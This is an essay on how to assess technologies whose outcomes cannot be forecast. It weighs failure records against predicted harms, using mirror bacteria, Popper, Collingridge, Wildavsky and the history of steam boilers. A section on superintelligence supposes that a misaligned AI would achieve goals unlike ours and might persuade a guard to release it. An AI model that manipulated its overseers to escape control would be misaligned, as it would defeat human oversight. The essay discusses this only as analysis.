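# Judging a Technology Whose Outcomes Cannot Be Forecast: Failure History or Anticipated Outcomes

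## The two views and what each claims

Technology assessment is the study of how a new technology will affect people and their surroundings, and of whether and on what terms it should go ahead. It began in the United States in the 1960s, with questions about supersonic aircraft, pollution and genetic screening. Some technologies are so new that nobody can forecast their outcomes, and assessors disagree about how to judge them. On the constructivist view, assessors should judge a technology by what engineers have built and how it has failed so far. On the predictive view, they should judge it by the outcomes that theory and reasoning suggest, including outcomes that nobody has yet seen. The dispute has come up over nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops, and is now active in artificial intelligence.

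### Mirror bacteria

In all known life, DNA and RNA consist of right-handed building blocks and proteins of left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports a current estimate that doing so is 10 to 30 years away. Ireland also notes that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells.

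Five years later, some of the scientists who had welcomed the idea were warning against it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) reason from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria. Bacteria constantly leak through the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. It recognises them largely through molecules of the normal handedness, so it might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, which could then multiply unchecked in the body. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common enough in nature and inside possible hosts. The 38 scientists conclude that they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads across many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Some steps in the argument rest on experiments, such as those showing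 that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, and the other steps are inferences.

Ting Zhu runs a laboratory in Hangzhou that makes mirror-image molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) points to three decades of work on mirror proteins, DNA and RNA, dozens of which are now drug candidates. Zhu's own group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a much simplified mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins), and it is still years from success. Zhu thinks it would be premature to halt the field over a mirror organism that is still so remote, just as it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities were electrified. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the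 molecular biologist Andrew Ellington compares the warning to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime thirty years later.

No mirror bacteria have ever existed, so their lack of past failures tells an assessor little. Predictions of what they would do are long and detailed, but Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, notes that such predictions are hard to verify without experiments on the organism itself.

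### Evidence and burden of proof

Each view makes a claim about evidence and a separate claim about action. The constructivist holds that people should judge how dangerous a technology is by the failures they have observed, and should give little weight to forecasts that don't rest on such observations. The constructivist also holds that anyone who wants to stop or restrict the technology must first show that it does harm. The predictive assessor holds that a well-reasoned expectation of harm is evidence even before the harm has happened, and that the makers must show that it will not happen before they go ahead.

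A standard of evidence sets what counts as evidence and how much is enough, while a burden of proof sets which side loses when there isn't enough. Suppose two assessors agree that the chance of a mirror bacterium spreading lies somewhere between negligible and large, and that nobody can narrow it down. If the makers carry the burden, nobody builds the organism, but if the critics carry it, the work goes on. The assessors may therefore reach different decisions because they place the burden on different sides, and its placement matters more when there is less evidence.

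Adamala and colleagues place the burden of proof on the makers, arguing that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Ireland quotes a similar appeal from a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California against creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The appeals have had some effect, and writers in Think Global Health know of no scientist who still aims to make mirror life.

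A person can accept one of the claims without the other. Zhu concedes that the properties that make mirror molecules useful, their durability and the mild immune response they provoke, could also make some mirror organisms harmful, and considers a ban on creating dangerous organisms uncontroversial. Zhu therefore accepts expected harm as evidence, but would not let it stop basic research at present, and so leaves the burden for now with those who want a halt.

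The opposite combination appears in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), a defence of the precautionary principle, which in its stronger forms requires whoever proposes a dangerous action to show that it is safe. The paper expresses doubt that engineers can predict what an intervention in a complex environment will do, and a constructivist would agree. But it argues that the less we trust scientific models, the higher we should judge the risk of ruin to be, so distrust of forecasts is a reason to restrain the makers.

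People who share the predictive standard of evidence can still disagree about what the evidence shows. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that David Perrin, a synthetic chemist, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger. He wanted a fuller discussion of two other theoretical considerations, how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that might work.

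Views on artificial intelligence divide the same way. Luusua and Ylipulli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Risk in Design*, contrast the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the long view and warns of subjugation by a superhuman AI, with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who extrapolates from the technology's present state over the next few years. Extrapolation is also prediction, and any constructivist who gives advice about next year is predicting, so the disagreement is over how far beyond the observed cases a prediction can reach and still be credible. On how to act, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the *safety case*, in which a developer convincingly demonstrates that a system is safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it can draw on both test results and forecasts.

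### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The value of either kind of evidence depends on what the assessor does not know. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, illustrates the standard terms from decision theory. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces *risk*, because the gambler can list the outcomes and calculate the probability of each. An explorer entering a jungle where no human has been faces *uncertainty*. The jungle contains tigers and poisonous snakes, but nobody can do more than guess the probability of an attack. It probably also contains undescribed species, some of them dangerous. The explorer is in *ignorance* about those, because even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Hansson calls such hazards "unknown dangers" and notes that decision theorists later extended the term "uncertainty" to cover them, so ignorance is best treated as an extreme form of uncertainty.

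Hansson argues that new technologies are far more like a jungle, where the probabilities of dangers are unknown and some dangers are unknown too, than a casino, where the odds are known. He calls forgetting this the "tuxedo syndrome". Lethal infection by a mirror bacterium is like a tiger in the jungle, because Adamala and colleagues can describe the danger but don't assign it a probability. Such an organism might also have effects nobody has thought of, which are like the jungle's undescribed species.

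Uncertainty can become risk once a technology has a good enough *failure record*, meaning its observed failures and the number of trials or hours of use in which they occurred. An engineer learns very little from three airbags failing to open without knowing whether there were ten collisions or ten million. Hansson uses airbags to show the limits of such records. For a make of car already on the road, accident statistics give the probability of failure. A new model has had no accidents, so the engineer has to use figures from earlier models. Those models are then the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new case. This is reasonable if the construction is essentially the same, but not if it has changed much.

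A truly new technology may have no comparable past cases to judge it by. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) calls history a poor guide to the risks of innovations, because they break new ground and the statistics are insufficient. *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty* goes further, stating that probabilities are always unavailable for future technologies whose basic structure differs from anything in use. In the dispute over mirror life, much of the disagreement lies in which past cases each side chooses for comparison. Adamala and colleagues point to invasive species with few predators and to accidents in high-containment laboratories, while Zhu points to alternating current and molecular cloning, and Ellington to the transistor.

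It also matters what an assessor counts as a failure. In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Karpf distinguishes the trouble that comes when a technology breaks down from the trouble that comes when it works as advertised, but at a larger scale. A list of breakdowns will miss the second kind. Mirror bacteria would be an example, because an organism that resists viruses and evades immune defences would be doing what its designers had once hoped for.

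*Irreversible harm* is harm that nobody can undo and that leaves no later trial in which to apply the lesson. A faulty airbag may kill a driver, but this meets only the first condition, because the manufacturer can recall the cars and build a better airbag. Adamala and colleagues expect no such second chance if a mirror bacterium gets loose in the wild, because nobody could deploy antibiotics or engineered viruses throughout the world's ecosystems on a sufficient scale.

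### The labels

"Constructivist" and "predictive" are descriptive labels, not the names of established schools. The closest established pair is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's contrast between resilience (responding to harm after it appears and recovering from it) and anticipation (predicting harm and preventing it). The constructivist, in the sense used so far, judges a technology by what people have constructed. *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology, recalls a conjecture by the mathematician John von Neumann that provides a respectable reason for doing so. He suggested that the simplest way to describe some kinds of behaviour may be to describe the structure that generates them. Where that is true, no shorter theory will predict the behaviour, and people may have to build the structure and watch what it does.

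The word already has other uses. Social constructivists about technology hold that society shapes what a technology becomes, so the effects of gene editing, for example, will depend on the attitudes and institutions around it. This is a claim about causes, so someone can accept it and prefer either kind of evidence.

Sociologists of risk use "constructivist" as the opposite of "realist". *Is googling risky?* (2023), a survey study of web search, describes constructivist theories as stressing cultural and social influences on what people regard as a risk, and as rejecting the distinction between experts and laypeople. According to *Contradictory approaches?* (2009), risk-constructivists focus on how industrial societies communicate about risks and neglect how those societies materially produce them, while risk-realists do the reverse. Adamala and Zhu are both realists in this sense, since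 they are arguing about what a microbe would do.

Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment, which brings users and others whom a technology will affect into the design process while the design can still change. It is a procedure that someone holding either view could adopt.

### Strong and moderate versions

Both views come in versions that are easy to knock down and versions that are not.

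| Version | What counts as evidence | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Strong constructivist | Only observed failures of the technology itself | Critics must show actual harm before anyone restricts it |
| Moderate constructivist | Observed failures first, and theory where experiments on parts or predecessors support it | Makers may proceed in steps, with checkpoints at which the rules can tighten |
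| Moderate predictive | Observed failures, and also expected harms with a stated mechanism that others can test | Makers must show safety where the expected harm is grave and irreversible, and may otherwise proceed |
| Strong predictive | Any harm that theory cannot exclude | Makers must exclude every such harm before the first trial |

None of the scientists above defends the strong version of either view. A strong constructivist would have to wait for the first outbreak before objecting to mirror bacteria, and Zhu does not ask for that. Hansson objects to the strong predictive version because almost any decision may lead to disaster through some unforeseeable chain of causes, so a person who took every such possibility into account could never decide anything.

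Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on mirror proteins and nucleic acids themselves, want most synthetic-cell research to continue, and invite others to prove them wrong. But they think nobody should make mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards such as dependence on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, because a later engineer could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, think this position goes beyond standard precaution and call it "anticipatory research restraint", since it targets the steps towards a capability before anyone has it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, also put prevention first and advise treating resilience as a constrained backup plan.

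Zhu's alternative is to keep updating the rules as knowledge accumulates, with a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary, non-mirror cell from its parts. This works only if that checkpoint comes well before anyone can make a mirror cell. Zhu thinks it would, because a mirror cell would be much harder to synthesise than an ordinary one. Adamala is less sure of the interval and, according to Ornes, would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, after which the remaining steps look fairly straightforward. The moderate versions of the two views seem to differ mainly over this interval, which is more a question of biochemistry than of philosophy.

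Some of the missing evidence could be gathered. *Microbial Primer*, a short introduction to mirror bacteria, advises against direct experiments but suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which is the same mismatch in reverse. Ireland reports simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, and says the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thinks a laboratory could test immune evasion without much difficulty and without making progress toward creating a mirror bacterium.

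All such tests face the problem of *transfer*, because evidence gathered on one system may not hold for another. A whole mirror bacterium would also carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more in nature. Zhu notes that these might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins do alone. Both moderate assessors have reason to want the experiments, but Zhu would keep building the ribosome while the results came in and Adamala would not.

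## What it means that outcomes cannot be forecast

People who call a technology unpredictable, as the economist Tyler Cowen does with AI, may mean that they do not know what steps a process will go through, what its result will be, how probable that result is, or even which results are possible. Hansson's distinction between risk, uncertainty and ignorance concerns how probable the results are and which ones are possible. It does not separate the steps of a process from its result, and some arguments against forecasting go wrong by confusing the two.

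### Steps, results, probabilities and lists

Nobody can predict a pinball's full path. According to AI Impacts, a research group, after 12 bounces an atom-sized uncertainty about the ball's position grows as large as the disks the ball hits, so predicting the path any further is impossible even in principle. But the player still knows that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

People can also know every step of a process without being able to predict its outcome. A chemist can know every step in the synthesis of a new drug and have little idea what the drug will do to a patient. Even a programmer who wrote the rule for every step of a program can sometimes find out what it will produce only by running it, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Some features of the result may still be predictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites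 work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who predicted the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible processes while ignoring the small-scale details.

We may not know which outcome will occur, how probable an outcome is, or what all the possible outcomes are. These kinds of ignorance are mostly independent, except that someone who has no idea how probable a result is cannot know that it will happen. We can't say how the next toss of a fair coin will land, even though we know the probability. If the coin is bent, we still know every possible result, but not the probabilities. A life insurer can estimate quite accurately how likely a forty-year-old is to die within the year, but cannot list everything else that might happen that year.

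How much is unknown also depends on how finely the assessor describes the outcomes. Nobody could list all the ways in which a mirror bacterium might change a forest, but "more than half the trees die" and "half or fewer die" cover every possibility. An assessor who cares mainly about harm can often use a coarse list like this. Coarser forecasts are more likely to be right but less useful, as when a passenger with a connection to catch is told only that the train will arrive this afternoon. A coarse list also leaves the probabilities as uncertain as before.

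### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument against forecasting history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper's target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict what must come next. Marx's prediction that capitalism would collapse was the main example. The argument goes as follows:

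1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicists are therefore attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's short defence of it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", and uses the internet as its own example. If somebody in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery. Popper found his short defence convincing but did not regard it as a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he published a formal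 proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he took this to hold for whole societies too.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has now, then of course nobody has it now. The article compares this to a professor telling a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can answer a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's logic doesn't show that there will be any unforeseen discoveries. The article adds that there almost certainly will be, given how many there have been. This seems right, and it means that step 2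 rests more on historical experience than on logic, though that experience is probably enough for someone assessing a technology.

Popper's argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He accepted that economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He also distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and Popper thought modern society was none of these.

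### Whether the argument rules out predicting harm

Popper's objection applies to a forecast of harm only to the extent that the harm depends on knowledge nobody yet has. The warning about mirror bacteria depends on such knowledge less than it might seem to. Adamala and colleagues predict, from existing biology, that a mirror bacterium could spread if someone made one and it escaped. They do not predict that someone will make one. Popper's argument is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the warning, but it is a good reason to distrust the estimate of when someone could make a mirror bacterium, because that date depends on how quickly biologists solve problems they have not yet solved.

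New knowledge might also prevent a harm that people have correctly foreseen. As the philosopher McDonough puts Popper's point, unforeseeable advances in knowledge might thwart any prediction about human development. For example, someone may invent a remedy for mirror bacteria that works in the wild. A forecast of harm therefore holds only if nobody finds a remedy. But people cannot count on a remedy, since nobody knows what it would be. Forecasts of safety have the same weakness, because someone may discover a way to misuse a technology that looks harmless today.

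Some harms depend on future discoveries, but even these can sometimes be forecast in general terms. A bank can predict that burglars will eventually find a way into its present safes without knowing what the method will be. Mises Wire mentions a similar reply to Popper, that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build one.

The argument rules out a complete forecast of a technology's effects, and any detailed forecast of a harm whose mechanism has not yet been discovered. Popper concluded that governments should proceed by "piecemeal social engineering", changing one thing at a time so that they can notice unintended effects and correct them. His approach is close to the constructivist view, but it assumes that the effects can be corrected.

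### Horner's case against forecasting

David Horner, who writes on computer ethics, is more sceptical than Popper. Many people in that field hope to foresee and prevent the harmful side effects of computing. In *The error of futurism*, Horner (2003) argues that this hope is ill-founded for three practical reasons. First, forecasters never have complete information. Second, forecasts can change what they predict, as when a newspaper predicts a run on a bank and so starts one, which Horner, following Popper, calls an Oedipus effect. Third, technologies have "revenge effects", often doing the opposite of what their designers intended. In *Nanoethics*, Horner concludes that when a technology is pervasive and embedded in society in complex ways, our ability to know its future "vanishes practically to zero". Horner adds elsewhere that values also change, so a forecaster who predicted the effects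 correctly might still be wrong about which of them people will regard as harms.

There is also a logical argument against forecasting, but it is too broad. Horner argues that "future event" does not describe a kind of event in the way that "sudden event" does. Until it happens, a future event is only an unrealised possibility, so there is nothing yet for a forecast to be about. The same reasoning would rule out forecasts of next year's eclipses, which astronomers predict to the minute.

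One of the three objections Horner reports from critics concerns the millennium bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so programmers could tell that some would read 2000 as 1900, and they knew both the date of the trouble and the cure. Horner thinks the same episode shows how hard accurate prediction is. Both sides have a point, because programmers knew the mechanism in advance but nobody knew how many systems would fail or how much damage would follow. Many organisations repaired their software before the date, so nobody could check afterwards whether the worst forecasts would have come true without the repairs. This is an Oedipus effect, in which a prediction influences the event it predicts, but it is hardly an argument against warnings, since people who issue them usually hope to prevent what they predict.

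The critics also say that it is a fallacy to go from "we can't know everything" to "we can know nothing". This seems right, at least as a reply to Horner's strongest wording. Horner also accepts that people may forecast when they have enough knowledge, experience and evidence, and that they can reasonably use the past as a guide. Many predictive assessors would agree with this demand for better evidence, but it fits badly with Horner's *Googling the Future*, which calls technological forecasting essentially fraudulent. The target there is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses a "law of accelerating returns" to predict that humans and machines will merge. Horner replies that Kurzweil has mistaken a local and perhaps temporary pattern for a principle. Popper made the same complaint about historicists who treated trends as laws, and the argument is much better against Kurzweil than against forecasting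 in general.

The critics call Horner's position a counsel of despair because it seems to leave no basis for policy. Horner replies that whether something could happen, whether it should, and whether it will are separate questions, and only the last requires prophecy. Horner's *Policies for a 'nanosociety'* therefore recommends a fallibilist approach to nanotechnology, in which people treat their moral judgements, like their factual ones, as open to correction.

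More recent writers still disagree about this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that merely reacting to technological change has proved inadequate. He defends anticipation within a "technological horizon", roughly the possible worlds people can reliably envision by projecting from present technology. *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, from the Stuttgart computing centre HLRS, criticizes advocates of anticipation for not testing whether their forecasting methods work better than random guessing.

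### Collingridge's dilemma

Horner takes the phrase "decisions under ignorance" from David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge argued that people can change a technology cheaply while it is young, but cannot easily tell what its effects will be until it is in wide use, when so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government could have guided the development of the car quite easily when there were few cars, but by the time smog and traffic had become serious problems, people had arranged their homes, jobs and shops around driving.

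Suppose that changing a technology costs $1 million at the start, and that the cost doubles every year as more people come to rely on it. If a harm becomes visible after ten years, correcting it will cost about $1 billion. If an assessor foresaw the harm after five years, correcting it then would cost $32 million. But if engineers had designed the technology so that the cost of changing it rose by only 20% a year, correcting the harm after ten years would cost about $6 million, even if no one had foreseen it.

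Collingridge preferred to keep technologies easy to change. He recommended "intelligent trial and error", in which many people make decisions separately, designs stay flexible, and mistakes do little damage and are quickly noticed. He also advised against technologies that do not allow this. The advice suits the constructivist view, but people who follow it still have to predict whether they will be able to correct the technology later. They will not be able to if the harm is irreversible.

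The dilemma has exceptions. Biologists described a serious danger from mirror bacteria before anyone had made any, when stopping the work was still easy. They could foresee it because the danger followed from the organism's basic structure. Early foresight is hardest in cases like a new communications technology, whose effects depend much more on what millions of users decide to do with it.

### The stronger chess player

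In chess, a weaker player can predict the result of a game much better than the moves. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to Regan's lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. A club player facing Deep Blue could have predicted with great confidence that it would win, but could not have predicted its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, explains that anyone who could predict every move could play those moves, and would then be as good as Deep Blue.

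Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what this confidence consists of. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change his forecast of any single move. It only leads him to give more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can predict the arrival.

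Arbital makes the point more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, the club player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose, as a simplification, that in each of 40 positions the player can narrow the opponent's choice to two moves, one sound and one a losing blunder, but cannot tell which is which. The player therefore gives each move a probability of ½. The probability that RandomBlue avoids a blunder in all 40 positions is (½)⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Deep Blue, if it can calculate far enough ahead, will find the sound move every time. The player's move-by-move forecasts are equally good in both games, but they don't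 include how the opponent chooses, which decides the result.

A surprising move also means something different in each game. If RandomBlue makes a move that the player thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, and the player's prospects improve. When Deep Blue passes over the move the player expected, it has calculated that its chosen move has a higher expected value, so the player has probably overlooked something and should expect to lose sooner.

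Arbital calls this state of knowledge *Vingean uncertainty*. An observer is less sure exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, but more sure of the final outcome. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a being with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

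Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay found this unremarkable, since a pinball also reaches the hole by an unpredictable path. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* added that many tosses of a fair coin will come out close to half heads, although nobody can predict a single toss. Another reader replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will finish, but that predicting the result of Kasparov's game from the probabilities of his moves also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

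The chess forecast therefore depends on knowing the opponent's goal and having good evidence that the opponent can achieve it. One reader pointed out that in Kasparov's case this evidence is a track record, the kind a constructivist asks for. The gap in ability matters too. Kasparov was nearly Deep Blue's equal, and Deep Blue won only two of their six games. In a simple game such as tic-tac-toe, the forecast fails altogether, because a person can learn perfect play and always draw.

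Even a reliable forecast of this kind covers only the result the agent is aiming for. The club player cannot say how long the game will last or which pieces will be left on the board, and the passenger cannot say whether the friend will scrape a parked car on the way. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* similarly argues that people could predict that a superintelligence with goals different from ours would succeed, but not what harmful side effects its actions would have. If they do not know its goals, they cannot predict the main result in any detail either. They may still predict some of the means, since energy, for example, is useful for almost any goal.

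### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turns the chess argument into a general proof about superintelligence. The claim is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
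2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof shows that a person could not predict all of the system's decisions. The person will get at least one wrong, but the proof does not establish how many or which. Even a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it has only one legal reply. The inference that someone who can predict the system's decisions must be as smart as the system is also questionable if the person has help. Someone who ran an exact copy of the system in identical circumstances could see its next decision without being nearly as intelligent. Yampolskiy might answer that this is observation, not prediction, and running the copy could be dangerous.

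Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular program behaves in a certain way, especially if it was designed to make the proof easy.

Yampolskiy says that the result does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also quotes writers who think that much about a superintelligence would be predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that its creators' values will largely determine what the world looks like afterwards, so a forecaster could draw up a fairly short list of outcomes, one for each plausible set of values. Michael Nielsen proposes using the laws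 of physics to exclude some possibilities.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof does not establish this, because it is about specific actions, while safety concerns outcomes. A prison guard cannot predict what a prisoner will try next, but can be sure the prisoner will not walk through a concrete wall.

Such confidence depends on how well people understand the setting. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes, think that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions, because chemists know the rules of chemistry and where they come from. The contributors are much less confident about human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood, and where past methods of manipulation have often surprised people. An agent that could not break through a wall might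 still persuade a guard to open the door, using a strategy that people would not have recognised in advance as likely to work.

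## The argument for learning from failures

If people cannot foresee what will go wrong with a technology, they may do better to try it, see what goes wrong and fix that. The best-known defence of this approach comes from Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist who contrasted resilience with anticipation. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident seemed to refute the article, but Wildavsky (1979) denied this four days later in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*.

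### Wildavsky's argument

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People gain knowledge by making errors and correcting them.
2. The harms that people can imagine are endless, but the harms that have actually happened are few.
3. Guarding against every imaginable harm uses up the resources that people would need to recover from a harm nobody had imagined.
4. Forbidding trials leaves errors undiscovered, so they go on doing damage.
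5. So a society that permits only "trial without error", meaning trials with a guarantee that nothing will go wrong, ends up less safe than one that proceeds by trial and error.

Wildavsky supports the first premise with examples from science, where researchers learn by rejecting hypotheses, and from democracy, where voters remove bad governments more reliably than they choose good ones. The fourth premise follows fairly naturally. The first models of anything are rarely reliable, and designers of the second generation cannot learn from them if nobody builds them. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed a test of trial without error.

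The third premise is the most original. Precautions cost money, and Wildavsky expected the cost to drive out small firms and leave a few large organisations that all do things the same way. The harms they had prepared for would become rarer, but an unexpected harm would strike everywhere at once, and nobody would have spare resources to deal with it.

Suppose a town can think of a hundred disasters, equally likely and equally damaging, and has enough money to prevent ten of them. Preventing ten removes 10% of the expected damage. If the same money would buy an emergency service that halves the damage from any disaster, including ones the town hasn't thought of, the service is much better. But prevention is better if the town has good reason to believe that the ten disasters account for more than half of the expected damage, or if the service would be useless against the worst of them.

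Wildavsky set similar limits on anticipation. He made the argument at book length in *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, reports that he preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky), an encyclopedia article he wrote with his son Adam, says that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is and whether an effective remedy exists. Resilience mainly requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which are useful against almost anything.

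The book adds that the same objects contain both safety and danger, so people cannot remove one risk without taking on another. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) applies this to AI policy and quotes Wildavsky's description of safety as "largely an unknown for which society has to search".

Wildavsky never claimed that trial and error was always best. In the letter he concedes that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond, and that the real choice between anticipation and resilience concerns "the balance between them". He would guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had considered a society so precarious that the slightest error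 could lead to catastrophe, and said that its members would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky therefore allowed an exception for irreversible harm, although the letter gives no rule for recognising such harm in advance.

Short thinks Wildavsky goes too far when he reasons that, because society keeps getting safer while people keep introducing new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and part of the gain in safety came from public-health monitoring, which governments set up to catch harm early. Short also objects that the people who suffer from the errors may not be the people who gain from the trials. Wildavsky was content to add up benefits and harms across the whole society, but a net benefit may do little for the people who are harmed.

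### Steam boilers

The history of the steam engine, which Wildavsky mentions only in passing, is a good test of the argument. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, tells much of it in a 2021 article in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*. James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have given more power for less fuel, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. Steamboat builders adopted them, and boilers began to explode. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848.

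Those totals make it look as though nobody was learning anything. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the explosions on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries, by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Their figures for four of the years work out like this:

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles |
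|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 80 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 282 | 24 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 10 | 150 | 5.6 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 111 | 2.2 |

Steamboat deaths were five times as high in 1851 as in 1825, but travel had grown about 36-fold, so each mile of travel had become much safer. Most of this improvement came before any effective regulation, which supports Wildavsky. It came from many small changes by builders and mechanics. One was the "doctor pump", which came into wide use in the years before 1852. Earlier pumps fed water to the boiler using power from the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed metal grew hot and weak, which is why boilers exploded mostly at or near docks. The doctor pump worked independently of the shaft, so it could keep feeding the boiler when the boat stopped.

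Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why. A popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The federal government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where a team deliberately blew up boilers in a quarry between 1831 and 1836. The team disproved the hydrogen theory and the belief that water injected into a boiler full of very hot steam would flash into vapour and burst it. The injected water made the pressure fall. Two decades of accidents had not settled either question. The team's report had a separate print run of only 500 copies, and many river engineers remained confused until the Patent Office distributed 10,000 copies of a summary in 1849.

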